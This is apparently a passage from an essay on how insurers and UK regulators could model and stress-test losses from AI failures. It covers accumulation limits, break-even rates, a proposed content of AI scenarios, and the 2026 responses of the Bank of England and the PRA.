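To decide which scenario deserves the most attention, the modeler needs to know the scenarios' relative rates as well as their sizes. Relative rates may be easier to judge than absolute ones. An $8 billion event adds more to the average loss than a $4 billion event unless the smaller one is at least twice as likely.

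An insurer can set an accumulation limit without estimating the event's rate. In the four-event model, a flawed update costs the insurer $7 million for each customer of provider X. If the insurer will risk no more than $500 million on that event, it can cover at most 71 of those customers.

The Bank of England also expects insurers to run reverse stress tests, which start from the insurer's failure and look for events that could cause it. If a $2 billion loss would ruin the insurer, a flawed update could cause that loss once the insurer covered 286 of X's customers. The insurer can act on that number without knowing how often such updates happen.

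An insurer can use a scenario in pricing only to calculate a break-even rate. If it collects $150 million a year to insure against an event that would cost it $3.5 billion, the premiums cover expected claims only if the event happens less often than about once in 23 years. When plausible rates fall both above and below that, the insurer should sell less cover or none. The insurer also needs a probability to apply capital rules based on the 1-in-200-year loss, though it can decide without one to hold at least enough capital to survive a particular scenario.

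One credible disaster scenario may be reason enough to delay releasing an AI model if nobody can say what would prevent it. A list of scenarios that the developer has dealt with is a weaker reason to release the model, because the list may be incomplete. But if every imaginable disaster justified a delay, nobody would release anything. The developer and regulator need at least a rough estimate of how much the release would raise the risk, compared with withholding the model or adding a safeguard.

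### What belongs in a scenario

Trout and colleagues want each AI scenario to describe the event, how losses would spread, the probable maximum loss (roughly the largest loss an insurer considers realistic) and the 1-in-100 or 1-in-250-year loss. They also want it to set out who pays, including the loss at which reinsurance starts (its attachment point), any cover that begins once a year's total claims pass a set amount, the reinsurance that reinsurers need for themselves, and how much capital the event would use up.

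Most of this list is sensible, and an insurer could use everything except the return periods without a probability. A 1-in-100-year loss is calculated from the whole catalog, so a single scenario doesn't have one unless the modeler treats that event as the only risk. The calculation also requires a rate, and with the range used earlier for flawed updates, the $3.5 billion loss could happen anywhere from once in 7 years to once in 167. Insurers disagreed about the likelihood of cloud outages and ransomware in 2022, even though they had claims and commercial models for cyber risk, so a precise return period for a new kind of AI failure would be very hard to defend.

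Modelers could instead report losses assuming the event happens, for example that half of the simulated losses exceed $3 billion and a tenth exceed $9 billion. They could then state how often the event would have to happen for each figure to matter. Readers with different views on frequency could use the same scenario, and the modelers would avoid presenting a guess about frequency as a measurement.

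### What supervisors have done

In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee called for the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority to run AI-specific stress tests. It warned that waiting could expose the public and the economy to "serious harm" (Claims Journal, 2026). The tests would prepare firms for market shocks triggered by automated systems, according to BusinessWorld's *Britain needs ‘AI stress tests’ for financial services, lawmakers say*. Trout and colleagues say their own request echoes the committee's, but a test of falling markets would not show an insurer how many claims a faulty AI model could cause.

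The Bank of England's April reply, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), denies that the Bank is taking a "wait and see" approach and agrees that stress tests are valuable, but does not promise one devoted to AI. The Bank, including the PRA, was instead analyzing scenarios for AI investment and adoption and working to add AI to its cyber and operational tests. It was also running simulations with foreign counterparts to see whether AI trading agents might all sell at once. A group of British authorities and financial firms had published two scenarios of attacks using new AI technologies, which firms could use in their own tests.

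Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reports that by October the Bank of England was considering AI turmoil as one option for its next test of the whole financial system, but had not decided. Its current test covers private markets and includes a fall in the value of AI companies and a setback to AI development. Neither the US Federal Insurance Office nor Lloyd's appears to have run an AI exercise by December 2026.

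The PRA's insurance test in May 2026 came closest to what a catastrophe modeler would want, although none of its five scenarios was an AI event. Over three weeks, insurers received updates on a hurricane, an earthquake, a windstorm, a market crash and the ransomware attack. Reinsurance absorbed about 72% of the insured losses across the exercise, according to Business Quarter. The cyber losses were fairly small before reinsurance but similar to those from natural disasters after it, which implies that insurers had passed on a smaller share of their cyber risk. Several insurers said they couldn't get enough detail about which technology and suppliers their customers depended on, information that an AI scenario would also need.

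According to *UK Insurers Urge Bank of England to Rethink 'Dynamic' Stress Test* (Seers and Tinson, 2026), insurers had already asked the PRA to rethink the exercise, partly because of the reporting it required. The PRA has no plans for another general insurance test before 2029. If the length of task that AI agents can complete kept doubling every four months, it would double eight times between the May 2026 test and January 2029. Insurers that want to know before then how they would cope with an AI catastrophe will have to run the exercise themselves.
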